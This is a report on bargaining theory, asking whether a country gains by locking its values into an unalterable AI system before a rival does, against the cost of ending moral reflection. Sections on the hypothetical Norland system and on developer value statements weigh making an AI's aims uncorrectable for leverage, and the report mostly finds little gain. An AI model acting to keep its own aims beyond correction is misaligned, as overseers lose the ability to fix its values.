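# Committing to values early: bargaining leverage against the cost of fixing unreflected values

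## The choice between committing now and continuing to reflect

Committing to values early is a bargaining strategy. A party fixes its values before its rivals fix theirs, hoping the rivals will adapt to it. But it can then no longer correct those values.

Suppose two countries, Norland and Sorland, expect to agree in about ten years on how to divide the metals, energy and living space that cheap spaceflight will open up across the solar system. Neither is sure what it should want from its share. Most Norlanders would currently fill theirs with prosperous human settlements, but they disagree about whether animals matter much and whether a digital mind could have interests. Sorlanders have similar disagreements. Norland's engineers then offer their government an AI system that would use the values most citizens hold today to negotiate for the country's share and then manage it. Once the system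 was on, nobody, including the government, could change its aims.

A value commitment is a step that prevents a party from later acting on values other than those it holds now, or imposes a heavy penalty for doing so. The alternative is continued reflection, in which a party examines its values and may revise them before acting on them irreversibly. This report calls the party that binds itself now the committer and the party that keeps its values open the waiting party. The argument for committing comes from Cold War work on the economics of bargaining, and the argument for waiting comes from recent moral philosophy.

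### The power to bind oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house buyer gains by making some of his own options worse. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. If the seller knows what it is worth to him, she has no reason to believe that $16,000 is his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Even a price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale, so she takes it unless she acts out of spite.

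Schelling made the essay the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, published in 1960 and reissued in 1980. It had a large influence on game theory. The economist Roger Myerson (2009) recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to build the modern theory, credited Schelling with being the first to point out how much depends on whether players can make firm commitments.

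The game of Chicken has the same logic in a simpler setting. Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road. Each wants the other to swerve, and both would rather swerve than crash. Here is one conventional way to score the outcomes, with the first driver's payoff before the second's:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
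| First driver goes straight | +1, −1 | −1000, −1000 |

Each driver's best move depends on what the other does. A driver does better by going straight if the other will swerve (+1 rather than 0), and by swerving if the other will go straight (−1 rather than −1000). If neither driver chooses at random, the game has two Nash equilibria, which are stable outcomes in which neither driver could have done better by changing only his own move. In each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. The payoffs don't favour either equilibrium, but custom sometimes determines which one occurs. Myerson describes a similar game in which two people each choose whether to claim a valuable asset or defer, and a shared belief that one of them owns it is enough to make the other defer.

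One driver can settle it by committing not to swerve. Suppose the first driver pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of the second. He can no longer swerve, which removes the top row of the table. The second driver now chooses between −1 and −1000, so he swerves. Schelling borrowed a phrase from accident law to describe this, saying that the committer leaves the other side with the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster.

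Failing to agree is worse in some bargains than in others. In the first game Schelling drew in his essay, players who reach no agreement get zero, as when a sale falls through. In Chicken, they crash. Norland and Sorland could be in either situation. Moving first helps in both, but a mistake is far worse in Chicken.

The commitment must be credible, which means that the rival can observe it and believes the committer will carry it out. A driver who throws out his steering wheel in the dark, where the other driver can't see it, loses the ability to steer and gains no leverage. It is also hard to make a rival believe in a commitment. Schelling noticed that the seller of the house could find the person who took the bet and offer a modest sum for the buyer's release, which would reopen bargaining over the price. He thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to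 bind themselves.

Two parties can also each commit before learning that the other has. Schelling imagined two parties bargaining by letter, where a final offer binds its author once signed but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign incompatible offers before either letter arrives, neither can change its demand, so bargaining breaks down and they face conflict or lose what they were going to share. When each side gains by committing first, both may commit too soon, a situation that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls a commitment race.

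The table doesn't show how often real governments win concessions this way. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), a critique in *International Politics*, argues that Schelling misrepresented the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam, the cases he used to illustrate and justify his approach. This criticism doesn't affect the table's logic, but it weakens any claim that the table predicts what states do.

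### Binding a demand and binding a value

The house buyer's bet bound him to a price without changing what he wanted from a house. It was a demand commitment, a binding refusal to accept less than a stated share (here, of the gains from the sale), whatever the party's values turn out to be. Norland's AI system would go further by also fixing the ends for which Norland uses its share. Why would anyone do that if a bet on the price is enough?

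Schelling was not writing about values in this sense, but his essay suggests an answer. He observed that a convincing commitment usually has to rest on some principle. A union's threat to strike for profit sharing is easier to believe than a threat to strike for exactly $2.07½ an hour, even if profit sharing works out to the same wage. He also doubted that a sophisticated negotiator could seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. If Norland has fixed its values, it can support its demand with a reason it will never outgrow. If Norland is still reflecting, Sorland may hope that it will care less about its demand next year.

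The same essay contains an objection. Before discussing the bet, Schelling considers a buyer who likes the house because it is near his business, and who moves the business so that the house really is worth only $16,000 to him. The seller would believe him, but the buyer would gain nothing, because he would be paying $16,000 for a house worth $16,000 to him. A value commitment can fail in much the same way, by winning a larger share while making that share worth less. Norland's position is worse than the buyer's in one respect, because the buyer knows that the house now suits him less, whereas a country that has stopped examining its values may never find out what it gave up.

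### The advice to wait

The case for waiting starts with past generations, which accepted as common sense things that now look horrifying. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks it extremely likely that the present generation is making similar mistakes, according to 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018). He gives the example of Aristotle, who thought about ethics as hard as anyone and still held that slavery was justified because some people could not live well without it. MacAskill argues that if humanity is going to spread to the stars, it could be worth spending hundreds or thousands of years on moral reflection first, to avoid taking its errors along.

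Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, calls such a period the Long Reflection. In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, he described it as the second step of a strategy for humanity. The first step is to reach what he calls existential security, by getting past the present threats to humanity's survival and prospects and setting up lasting safeguards against new ones. Humanity could then take its time, perhaps centuries, over questions such as how to govern a growing number of planets and how far people should alter their own bodies. Wrong answers could squander part of humanity's potential.

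*Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists proposed lengths for this period ranging from Ord's centuries to MacAskill's "perhaps" a million years. In support of the longer figures, MacAskill argues that if civilisation may last for billions of years, spending ten thousand years thinking about its aims is like a person spending a few minutes choosing a career. A government could find all of these figures absurd and still accept the main point, which is that people who make an irreversible choice based on unexamined values lose the benefit of whatever they would have learned by examining them first.

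The harder problem for Norland is that Ord's reflection begins only once the dangers are under control, while Norland has a rival and about ten years. *Long reflection* also records the objection that measures to reduce existential risk often close off moral options, so the two-step plan may not divide cleanly into a stage for safety and a later stage for values. For example, Norland's AI system might make the country's position more secure, but it would do so by settling in advance which values that position serves.

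### Why an AI with fixed values makes the choice pressing

Rulers have long tried to bind their successors and have often failed. Founders die, legislatures amend constitutions, and later generations reinterpret old texts. As a result, human institutions' commitments to values have been weaker than their founders hoped, but also less dangerous. An AI system that kept one set of aims could prevent much of this drift. It would not age, its operators could copy it, and a government could use it to enforce the old rules on citizens who had changed their minds.

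Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists several developments that could give the future a very persistent course, including institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), a global concentration of power, the widespread settlement of space and the first immortal beings. The author thinks it fairly likely, but is not very confident, that mechanisms of this kind will arrive within the lifetimes of people now living. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the paper it summarises, roughly estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This means that a good part of what is now undecided about how well things go in the long run would be decided by 2100. The figure is one person's judgement,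 but even a much smaller one would give Norland reason to worry about what it switches on.

Such a system would strengthen both the case for committing and the case for waiting. It might provide the reliable means of commitment that Schelling found missing in 1956, if Sorland could inspect it and become convinced that Norland had kept no hidden way to alter it. But it would also take away the room later generations have had to repair a bad choice. It also leaves less time for reflection. If Norland expects Sorland to have its own system in two years, each further year of reflection carries some risk of having to bargain with a committed rival, though an early agreement between the two might reduce that risk.

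A developer can make an AI system's aims unalterable or leave them open to correction. There is an obvious moral case for leaving them open, but the hope of gaining bargaining leverage is a reason to make them unalterable.

### Three possible losses and five quantities

Norland could lose part of the resource, the chance to correct its values, or the whole bargain, and arguments about these losses are easily confused. If Norland waits, it keeps the chance to correct its values, but Sorland may bind itself first and leave Norland to settle for the smaller portion. If Norland commits by switching the system on, it protects its share but immediately loses the chance to correct its values, even if the negotiation then goes perfectly. It also risks losing the whole bargain, because both countries might bind themselves to incompatible demands.

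Five quantities are enough to describe these losses, and a family example can illustrate each one. A brother and sister have to divide the contents of their late parents' house. The sister is thinking of booking a van to take the piano and the best furniture before they have talked.

| Quantity | What it measures | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline share (s) | The share a party expects if neither side commits | What would ordinary bargaining bring? | They talk it over, and she expects half. |
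| Committed share (d) | The share a committer takes if the other side gives way | What would a successful commitment bring? | She books the van, her brother lets it go, and she leaves with two-thirds. |
| Retained value (q) | What a unit of resources is worth when used by a party's present values, as a fraction of its worth under the values it would hold after reflection, judged by the latter | How much of the share's worth survives a decision to stop reflecting? | She chose things to impress guests. After long thought about how she wants to live, she rates them half as good, pound for pound, as what she would now choose. |
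| Collision chance (r) | The probability that the rival makes an incompatible commitment before either side sees the other's | How likely are both sides to bind themselves blindly? | Her brother may have booked his own van for the same piano that morning. |
| Breakdown payoff (b) | What a party is left with after a breakdown | How bad is it if neither side can retreat? | They go to court, and her legal fees exceed the value of anything she wins. |

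In the last example, b is negative because the sister ends up worse off than if there had been nothing to divide. For the house buyer whose purchase falls through, b is about zero.

Retained value is the least familiar of the five. It is judged by the party as it would be after reflection, because the party as it is today would give its own values the highest possible rating. Not every change of values is a correction. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, describes people who were fairly indifferent to the prospect of a child and became devoted once the child arrived. It also cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi which suggests that emigrants' values shift towards those of their new country. Some of these shifts may be improvements and others mere adaptation. Only those that the party would endorse on examination belong in q, and telling them apart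 is difficult even for one person, let alone for a country.

The collision chance r covers only the case in which the two sides commit without seeing each other's commitment, like the letters that cross in the post. Sorland might instead see Norland's commitment and refuse to give way, either on principle or because Norland had demanded more than Sorland could concede, a danger that Schelling also pointed out. That would end in the same breakdown, but r does not measure its likelihood, which depends on how Sorland reasons once it has seen the commitment.

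## Estimate the concessions that fixed values could win

Norland's gain from a successful commitment is the committed share minus the baseline share, or d − s. If Norland would get half of the solar system's resources through ordinary talks and 60 per cent through a commitment that Sorland yielded to, the commitment is worth ten percentage points, before subtracting any losses from committing. However much Norland demands, it wins nothing unless its commitment gives Sorland a reason to yield, and fixed values often don't. In that case d equals s, and Norland would give up reflection without gaining a larger share.

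### Whether fixed values would move the rival

An adviser can check this by asking whether the rival can observe the commitment, whether it is irreversible, and whether it makes fighting better for the committer than conceding. Asking in this order saves work, because a commitment that the rival cannot see or the committer can undo will win little, however strongly it favors fighting.

To observe the commitment, Sorland would have to learn what Norland's AI system aims at, which is much harder than learning that Norland has switched one on. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes how two AI agents, Alice and Bob, might handle such problems. He counts a change to one's own values as a commitment. In his model, each agent first has a period in which it can bind itself partly or wholly, think further, or develop better ways of committing. Each ends up with a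 procedure, which he calls a program, for deciding what to demand and what to do if talks fail. The agents bargain once each knows the other's program.

DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment in the model is fully credible, and acknowledges that this is a simplification. The model therefore helps set out Norland's options, but it doesn't show whether Sorland would believe Norland. He lists interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what happens inside an AI model, among the capabilities that AIs might develop to make commitments verifiable.

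Sorland also has some control over what it observes. Alice can stop herself from learning about Bob's commitments, to show him that he can't influence her by making one. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, since Bob might do the same. An adviser who assumes that Sorland will look at whatever Norland shows it overlooks this defence.

Irreversibility depends on who could undo the commitment and how hard that would be for them. Norland's government may be unable to edit the running system but still able to build a second one with different aims. If that would take six months, Sorland can wait. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, describe an experiment by Chen, Wang and Zong in which the players receiving an offer chose both a minimum they would accept and a penalty they would pay for backing down from that minimum. The players making the offers conceded more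 when the penalty was large enough to make backing down pointless.

Fixed values most often fail to win concessions because the agent holding them still does better by conceding than by fighting. Suppose Norland's system permanently aims to build as many human settlements as possible, and that twice the resources would build twice as many. A breakdown would leave Norland with a tenth of what is at stake, so b is 0.1. If Sorland offers 40 per cent, the system accepts, because it can build four times as many settlements that way as by fighting. Letting Sorland's engineers inspect the system would weaken Norland's position, because they could confirm that it would take 40 per cent.

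In general, a party whose values are satisfied in proportion to its share will refuse an offer only if the offer is smaller than b. Norland will therefore hold out for 60 per cent only if every smaller share is worth less than 0.1 to it. A penalty of 0.5 for accepting less than 60 per cent would be enough. The house buyer's $5,000 bet created a penalty of this kind. Fixing how Norland will use its share does not.

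Some values give their holder a reason to keep refusing an offer. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) studies a seller whose production cost may be higher than the price a buyer offers. If it costs him $60 to make the object and she offers $50, he loses $10 by agreeing, so he can credibly refuse for as long as he likes. Norland would be in the same position if it cared only about one enormous project that needed 60 per cent of the resources, because 59 per cent would be worthless to it. A country that considered giving way to be wrong in itself could also credibly refuse.

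In these cases the leverage comes from the content of the values, and fixing them only ensures that they last until the bargaining starts. A country that adopted such values to gain leverage would lose a great deal, because most of the agreements it could have reached would become worthless to it.

### Holding firm without settled values

A party can commit to a minimum share before it decides what it values. Whatever Norland concludes about animals or digital minds, it will probably want metal, energy and room to act on its conclusions, because resources serve most values. It could set up an enforceable rule to accept no less than 55 per cent, and decide later what to use it for. DiGiovanni gives an example of a program that works like this. Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob would accept it, and otherwise fights if she is offered less than half. The rule doesn't depend on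 what she would do with her share.

There are exceptions, since Norland might conclude after reflection that all that matters is a small population living well, and that 5 per cent is ample for this. If Sorland thinks this likely, it may hope that Norland's resolve will fade. The rule therefore has to bind even a future government that no longer sees a reason for it.

The table applies the tests to several things Norland might do. It assumes that a breakdown would leave Norland with little.

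| Step | Can Sorland observe it? | Is it irreversible? | Does fighting beat accepting less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland announces its values in a speech | It observes the speech, but not the values | No | No |
| It seals an AI system that values every extra unit of resources | Only with good inspection tools | Possibly | No |
| It seals a system that values nothing below 60 per cent | Only with good inspection tools | Possibly | Yes |
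| It binds itself to a minimum share, with a large penalty for accepting less | Yes, if the terms are public | Yes, if nobody can waive the penalty | Yes |

Fixed values can still add something to a bound share. Schelling's point about principles applies, since a country that has always held a certain view of its rights will find it easier to persuade others that it means what it says. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Fershtman and Gneezy (2001). Chlaß and Miettinen report that this experiment let players send delegates to bargain for them, with incentives the other side could see. Sending a delegate helped players whether they were making the offer or responding to one. A delegate with different incentives is a little like a country with different values. But the players didn't have to change what they wanted, so the result supports hiring a stubborn negotiator at least as much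 as becoming stubborn.

An adviser should therefore estimate d twice, once assuming Norland commits to fixed values and once assuming it commits only to a share and leaves its values open. If the estimates are 60 and 58 per cent, fixing its values gains Norland two percentage points, and only that gain can be weighed against what it loses by ending reflection.

### A developer's published statement of values

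AI developers already publish documents describing the values they want their systems to have. A rival probably shouldn't treat these as value commitments. Anyone can read the constitution Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026, for example, but reading it doesn't establish that training has given the models those values. A rival negotiating with a model would care more about the model's behaviour than about the text.

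Anthropic also writes in the constitution that it intends to revise the document as its understanding improves, and that parts of it may look badly mistaken in hindsight. The constitution asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI systems. A model that adopted the document's values would therefore accept some changes to its own values, which is nearly the opposite of what a party needs to bargain from fixed values. The constitution also sets no minimum share of any resource for which Claude should hold out. A rival who believed the whole document would therefore have no new reason to concede.

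As bargaining leverage, then, such a document leaves d at about s. A developer that expects to find errors in its system's values still has good reason to keep the power to fix them. DiGiovanni suggests a more binding version, listing "strong norms of impartiality/symmetry for bargaining in an auditable model spec" as an example of a partial commitment. (A model spec is a developer's statement of how its models should behave.) If the spec told a system to refuse anything less than an equal split, and outsiders could check that the system complied, a rival would have to take that refusal into account. This would be a demand commitment inside a document about values, and it would last only until the developer amended the document. Judging such a text therefore requires knowing who can amend it, how quickly they can do so, and whether systems trained on the old version would keep running afterwards.

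### What patience is worth

Once a commitment has passed the tests, the adviser needs a figure, and the usual starting point is a model in which nobody commits at all. In Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, two players take turns to propose a division of a pie. If one rejects the other's proposal, time passes and the pie is worth less to both. Write δ₁ for the fraction of its value that the pie keeps for the first proposer after each round of delay, and δ₂ for the same fraction for the second. There is only one division at which neither player could gain by holding out at any stage, and it gives the first proposer

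(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

Suppose each round takes a year and Norland proposes first. If both countries keep 98 per cent of the deal's value for each year of delay, Norland gets 50.5 per cent, with the extra half point coming from proposing first. If Sorland is less patient and keeps only 96 per cent, Norland's share rises to 68 per cent. If the figures are swapped, Norland gets 34 per cent. The countries agree immediately in all three cases. When one is more patient, it gets the larger share without waiting because the other knows that it could wait.

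Rubinstein's model gives an estimate of s. In this model, a party is weak if it needs an agreement soon. Keeping its values open doesn't by itself make it weak, though people often assume it does because the party isn't ready to decide. If Norland can live comfortably on what it has while it thinks, and Sorland urgently needs new metal, Norland's slowness is an advantage. Norland loses that advantage if Sorland can start mining without an agreement, because the pie would then shrink for Norland alone.

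Bargainers gain less from being patient than the formula implies. In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) varied patience by having each rejected offer delay payment by a week for some players and a month for others. Both sides knew each other's delay, and each rejection had a 25 per cent chance of ending the game. The players with the shorter delay did better, as the theory predicts, but on average by less than 3.5 per cent of the amount being divided. About half of all opening proposals were equal splits. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which also used players with unequal patience, found that fairness and learning shaped the results along with rational calculation.

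Rubinstein's result changes surprisingly little when both sides can commit. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) models players who can each visibly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. When players are equally patient, the advantage passes from the first proposer to the second, whose share approaches 1/(1 + δ) as the number of possible rounds grows and the cost shrinks towards zero. If δ is 0.98, that is 50.5 per cent. These commitments last only one round, unlike Norland's, but the result still suggests caution about any large d that relies on Norland's ability to commit when Sorland can commit too.

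### What a reputation for obstinacy is worth

Sorland may never be certain that Norland is committed. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyses bargaining in which each side thinks the other might be obstinate, meaning that it will always demand the same share and never take less. Even if the chance of this is small, flexible players have a reason to imitate obstinate ones. Each states a demand and waits, hoping the other will give in first.

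An example shows how this plays out. Norland and Sorland each demand 60 per cent, and each discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. Sorland thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Norland is obstinate, and Norland thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Sorland is. In equilibrium each side gives in at a steady rate that leaves the other just willing to keep waiting. If Norland demands a and Sorland demands a′, and Sorland's discount rate is r′, Norland's rate of giving in is

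r′(1 − a) / (a + a′ − 1),

which here is 0.05 × 0.4 / 0.2, or 10 per cent a year. Sorland's rate is the same.

The longer a side holds out, the more likely it seems to be obstinate. Norland would look certain to be obstinate after 23 years and Sorland after 30. (The time is minus the natural logarithm of the initial chance of obstinacy, divided by the rate of giving in.) These two dates have to coincide, because a flexible party would stop waiting once it was sure that its rival would never yield. Sorland therefore gives in at the very start with a probability of one half, which brings its date forward to match Norland's if it holds out. This gives Norland an even chance of getting 60 per cent at once. If Sorland doesn't give in at the start, the contest that follows is worth no more to a flexible Norland than giving in and taking 40 per cent. Its expected value is therefore 50 per cent of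 the pie.

If Sorland had thought Norland only 5 per cent likely to be obstinate, the two sides would have been evenly matched and Norland could have expected only 40 per cent. Doubling that probability to 10 per cent raised Norland's expected share by ten percentage points. Fixed values could help Norland in the same way, but only if they convinced Sorland that Norland was more likely to refuse a smaller share. A sealed system that would accept 40 per cent doesn't do that.

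A larger demand can also backfire. If Norland asks for 70 per cent and nothing else changes, its rate of giving in falls to 5 per cent a year. It then needs 46 years to seem certain to be obstinate, while Sorland needs 45. This makes Norland the weaker side, and its expected share drops from 50 per cent to 40. Pei and Vairo describe this as a trade-off between demanding more and building a reputation faster.

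Abreu and Gul also show that the delay disappears as the chance of obstinacy shrinks towards zero. If there are enough different demands that an obstinate player might make, the shares then depend on patience and end up inversely proportional to the discount rates. A Norland that discounts at 2 per cent a year would get two-thirds against a Sorland that discounts at 4 per cent. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in a laboratory and found that players did imitate obstinate types, broadly as predicted.

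In the example where both demand 60 per cent, d is 60 per cent, not the 50 per cent that Norland can expect on average. That average already allows for the chance that Sorland won't give in. An adviser who enters 50 per cent as d and then allows for that chance will count it twice.

### What commitments won in a laboratory

Chlaß and Miettinen tested binding commitments directly, with 288 students in Jena. Pairs of players divided 12 euros. A proposer offered a division, and a responder set the smallest amount she would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version of the game, neither player could commit. In another, the responder could first commit to a minimum that the computer would enforce, and the proposer saw it before making an offer. In the third, both players could commit at the same time, without seeing each other's choice.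 Everyone played 16 rounds, each against a new opponent.

If players cared only about money, a responder who could commit would demand 10 euros, and the proposer would grant it because he could not get more than 2 euros. No responder demanded 10, and most demanded about half of the 12 euros. The table compares the prediction with payoffs in the final round. The payoffs are regression estimates, so a row can add up to slightly more than 12.

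| Who could commit | Predicted responder payoff | Estimated responder payoff | Estimated proposer payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Responder only | 10 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Both | 10 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Commitment raised the responder's payoff by more than 2 euros, but this is weak evidence for a high d because hardly any of the money came from the proposer, whose payoff didn't change by a statistically significant amount. The gain came from bargains that no longer failed. By the last rounds, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely when only the responder could commit than when nobody could, and 26 points more likely when both could. Nearly all pairs agreed in the late rounds of both commitment games, so about a quarter of the pairs without commitment must still have been failing to agree. With commitment, the proposer could see the responder's minimum and no longer had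 to guess what the responder would accept.

Chlaß and Miettinen write in their conclusion that when only responders could commit, they earned more than proposers. But they found no significant difference when they analyzed the payoffs, so it is safer to say the two sides earned about the same.

One explanation that fits the data is that responders didn't ask for more because proposers resent a demand for more than half and will give up money to punish it. Suppose a resentful proposer counts each euro the responder gets as a loss of θ euros to himself. He then prefers a breakdown to any demand above 10/(1 + θ) euros. If θ is two-thirds, the limit is 6 euros, half the pie.

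The experiment carries over well to a bound share and poorly to fixed values. The computer made every commitment visible and irrevocable, and those are the conditions Norland would find hardest to meet. The responders bound an amount of money without changing what they wanted it for. They also had practice, and agreement in the commitment games became more common over the rounds, whereas Norland can fix its values only once. Without commitment, the responder was the weaker party, and commitment raised her share to half. Norland already expects half, so the experiment gives it little reason to hope for much more.

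### What a buyer's pledge won in a Japanese market

*Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining* (Kuno, 2026) examines field data on 12,451 listings of a used iPhone model from 2020 and 2021 on Mercari, Japan's largest online marketplace for second-hand goods. Buyers haggled in public comments under each listing and did not have to pay after a seller accepted their offer. In 37 per cent of accepted offers, the buyer who made the offer never completed the purchase. About 41 per cent of offer messages contained wording that promised immediate payment.

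Kuno found that, at the same discount, offers with a pledge were 27 percentage points more likely to succeed. Asking for a further 10 per cent off the list price reduced the chance of acceptance by about 14 points, so a pledge offset roughly an extra 20 per cent off. The pledges were somewhat reliable, since buyers who made them were 9 points less likely to walk away after the seller accepted.

The 20 per cent figure would be a poor guide to d. It describes how much discount a pledge could make up for, and actual discounts were far smaller, with the average phone selling for 97 per cent of its list price. Part of the difference may also reflect the kind of buyer who makes a pledge, because the comparison is not an experiment and, in Kuno's model, the buyers who commit are those who value the phone more.

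The pledge also differs from fixed values because the buyer promised to complete the deal, which the seller wanted, while Norland would be threatening to refuse one. A seller can accept less from a buyer who is sure to pay because the sale is less likely to fall through. Fixed values could help Norland in a similar way if Sorland feared that a change in Norland's values would undo any agreement. Sorland might then concede a little to get a partner whose aims won't change. Norland could probably get most of that benefit by binding itself to the agreement instead of fixing its values.

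Kuno also used the model to estimate that if every buyer had to commit, sellers would raise their list prices by an average of 281 yen, on phones listed at about 14,500 yen. Buyers would lose an average of 195 yen each, partly because they could no longer look for a better deal while they bargained. A pledge that helps one buyer may therefore not help when every buyer has to make it. If several countries negotiating with Sorland all fixed their values, an estimate of the concessions based on the first country would be too high for the rest.

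### A working figure, and signs that it is too high

For a party that expects half without committing, this evidence supports a d of between 50 and 60 per cent, and 60 is generous. The range is a judgement, since nobody has measured what fixed values win in a negotiation between states or AI systems. A higher figure is easier to defend for a party with a low baseline, like the responders in Jena, because its rival can give ground without falling below an even split. An adviser should suspect that an estimate of d is too high if any of the following is true:

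- It comes from a model in which the rival concedes everything down to its breakdown payoff. In the Jena experiment, that assumption predicted 10 euros for responders who ended up with about 6.
- The committer would still accept a smaller share if the rival simply waited. The rival's analysts will work this out, especially if the committer has let them inspect its system.
- A bound share would win nearly as much. The estimate then measures the leverage of the demand and credits it to the values.
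- The baseline came from a bad year or a clumsy negotiator. An s that is too low makes an ordinary improvement look like a concession.
- The rival can wait longer than the committer. A sealed system does nothing to reduce Norland's need for an early deal, and it may increase that need if the system is expensive to run and can't start work until the countries agree.
- The estimate takes no account of what the rival would do with the same technology. If Sorland can seal a system of its own a year later, Norland's 60 per cent may last only until the next negotiation.

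## Ask whether a rational rival would give way

A commitment can pass every test in the last section and still fail. Suppose Sorland has inspected Norland's system and knows that nobody can alter it and that Norland would rather fight than take less than 60 per cent. Sorland can still refuse to give way. The collision chance r doesn't measure that risk, so an adviser needs to estimate separately how likely Sorland is to give way.

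The chance that Sorland gives way has to be high for Norland to gain from committing. Suppose ordinary talks would give each country 50 per cent of the resources and a breakdown would leave each with 10 per cent. If Sorland gives way with probability p, a Norland that demands 60 per cent expects 60p + 10(1 − p), which is more than 50 only if p is above 80 per cent. A demand for 70 per cent needs p to be above 67 per cent. Both thresholds leave out what Norland loses by ending its reflection, so the real ones are higher.

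### The case for giving way

When Sorland decides, it cannot change Norland's demand. It gets 40 per cent if it concedes and 10 per cent if it refuses, so it concedes, for the same reason that the second driver in Chicken swerves after seeing the other driver's steering wheel fly out of the window.

Philosophers call this way of choosing causal decision theory. The agent picks the act with the best consequences and treats everything the act can't affect as settled. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an entry on a reference site, applies it to a game in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who follows causal decision theory accepts an offer of $1, because $1 is better than nothing. So does a responder who follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had chosen.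 The offer has already been made, so learning that it had refused would only tell the responder that it gets nothing.

If Sorland is known to reason like this, Norland has no reason to stop at 60 per cent. It could demand 85, and Sorland would take the remaining 15 because a breakdown is worth only 10. Kokotajlo's worry in *The Commitment Races problem* is about agents that choose purely by expected consequences.

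Most people don't behave this way. The *Ultimatum Game* entry reports that human responders almost always accept $5 and reject offers more often the further they fall below that, and that 85 per cent of proposers offer at least $4. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares two groups of responders, and in one, a group of Kenyan farmers, almost half rejected an offer of 30 per cent. A proposer who tried to keep 70 per cent against those farmers could therefore expect little more than 35 per cent on average, much less than he would probably have got by offering an even split.

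A causal decision theorist would say that the farmers threw money away. But a proposer who knew they would refuse low offers would have offered more, and the farmers would have ended up richer than responders who accept anything. Some decision theorists think this makes refusal rational.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Sorland could ask which policy for responding to commitments it should have adopted before Norland made one. The response under that policy can differ from the best response now, because Norland decides whether to commit partly by predicting how Sorland will respond.

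If Norland predicts that Sorland will concede, it commits to 60 per cent and Sorland gets 40. If it predicts that Sorland will refuse, it bargains normally, because committing would leave Norland with 10, and Sorland gets 50. Refusing is therefore the better policy for Sorland, which never has to refuse if Norland predicts correctly.

Updateless decision theory builds this reasoning into every choice. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best given what it believed at the start, whatever it learns later. The standard example is a bet on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the person running the bet asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $450 (half of $1,000 minus half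 of $100), so an updateless agent pays.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who helped develop this family of theories, argues in a comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that an updateless agent can learn anything it likes, because it responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted. On his view, the agent doesn't have to avoid information, though people sometimes read the theory that way. This would give Sorland a safer defence than refusing to look at Norland's commitment. It could inspect the system thoroughly, confirm that the demand is real, and turn it down anyway.

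Logical decision theory leads to much the same advice from a different starting point. An agent treats its choice as the output of a reasoning procedure, and other agents may have predicted that output before they acted. In the ultimatum game, as Arbital explains, the responder can consider that the proposer may have chosen the offer by reasoning about how the responder would answer. If the responder would accept $1, the proposer has a reason to offer only $1.

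The obvious objection is that if Norland commits anyway, Sorland gives up 30 percentage points to uphold a policy that has already failed to deter. A defender of the policy would reply that Sorland can't keep the deterrent while planning to drop it at that point. If Norland can predict that Sorland will reconsider, it will commit and wait.

### Yudkowsky's policy for unfair offers

If you refuse every unfair offer, you lose deals with rivals who have made an honest mistake. Yudkowsky proposes refusing just often enough that a rival gains nothing by making an unfair offer. *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates his rule for a pie of ten. If an even split is fair and someone offers you four while keeping six, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer can expect slightly less than the five that a fair offer would have brought.

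Suppose Norland offers Sorland 30 per cent where 50 is fair, and a breakdown leaves both with nothing. Norland is trying to keep 70, so Sorland accepts with a probability just under 50/70, or about 71 per cent. Norland's expected share is then just under 50, so it gains nothing by demanding more than 50. Sorland gives up about nine points to achieve this, because its expected share is about 21 rather than the 30 it could have had by accepting.

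The rule needs a correction if Norland keeps something after a breakdown, because refusals then hurt it less. If Norland demands D, regards b as its breakdown payoff, and would get 50 from a fair deal, Sorland has to keep its chance of accepting below

(50 − b) / (D − b).

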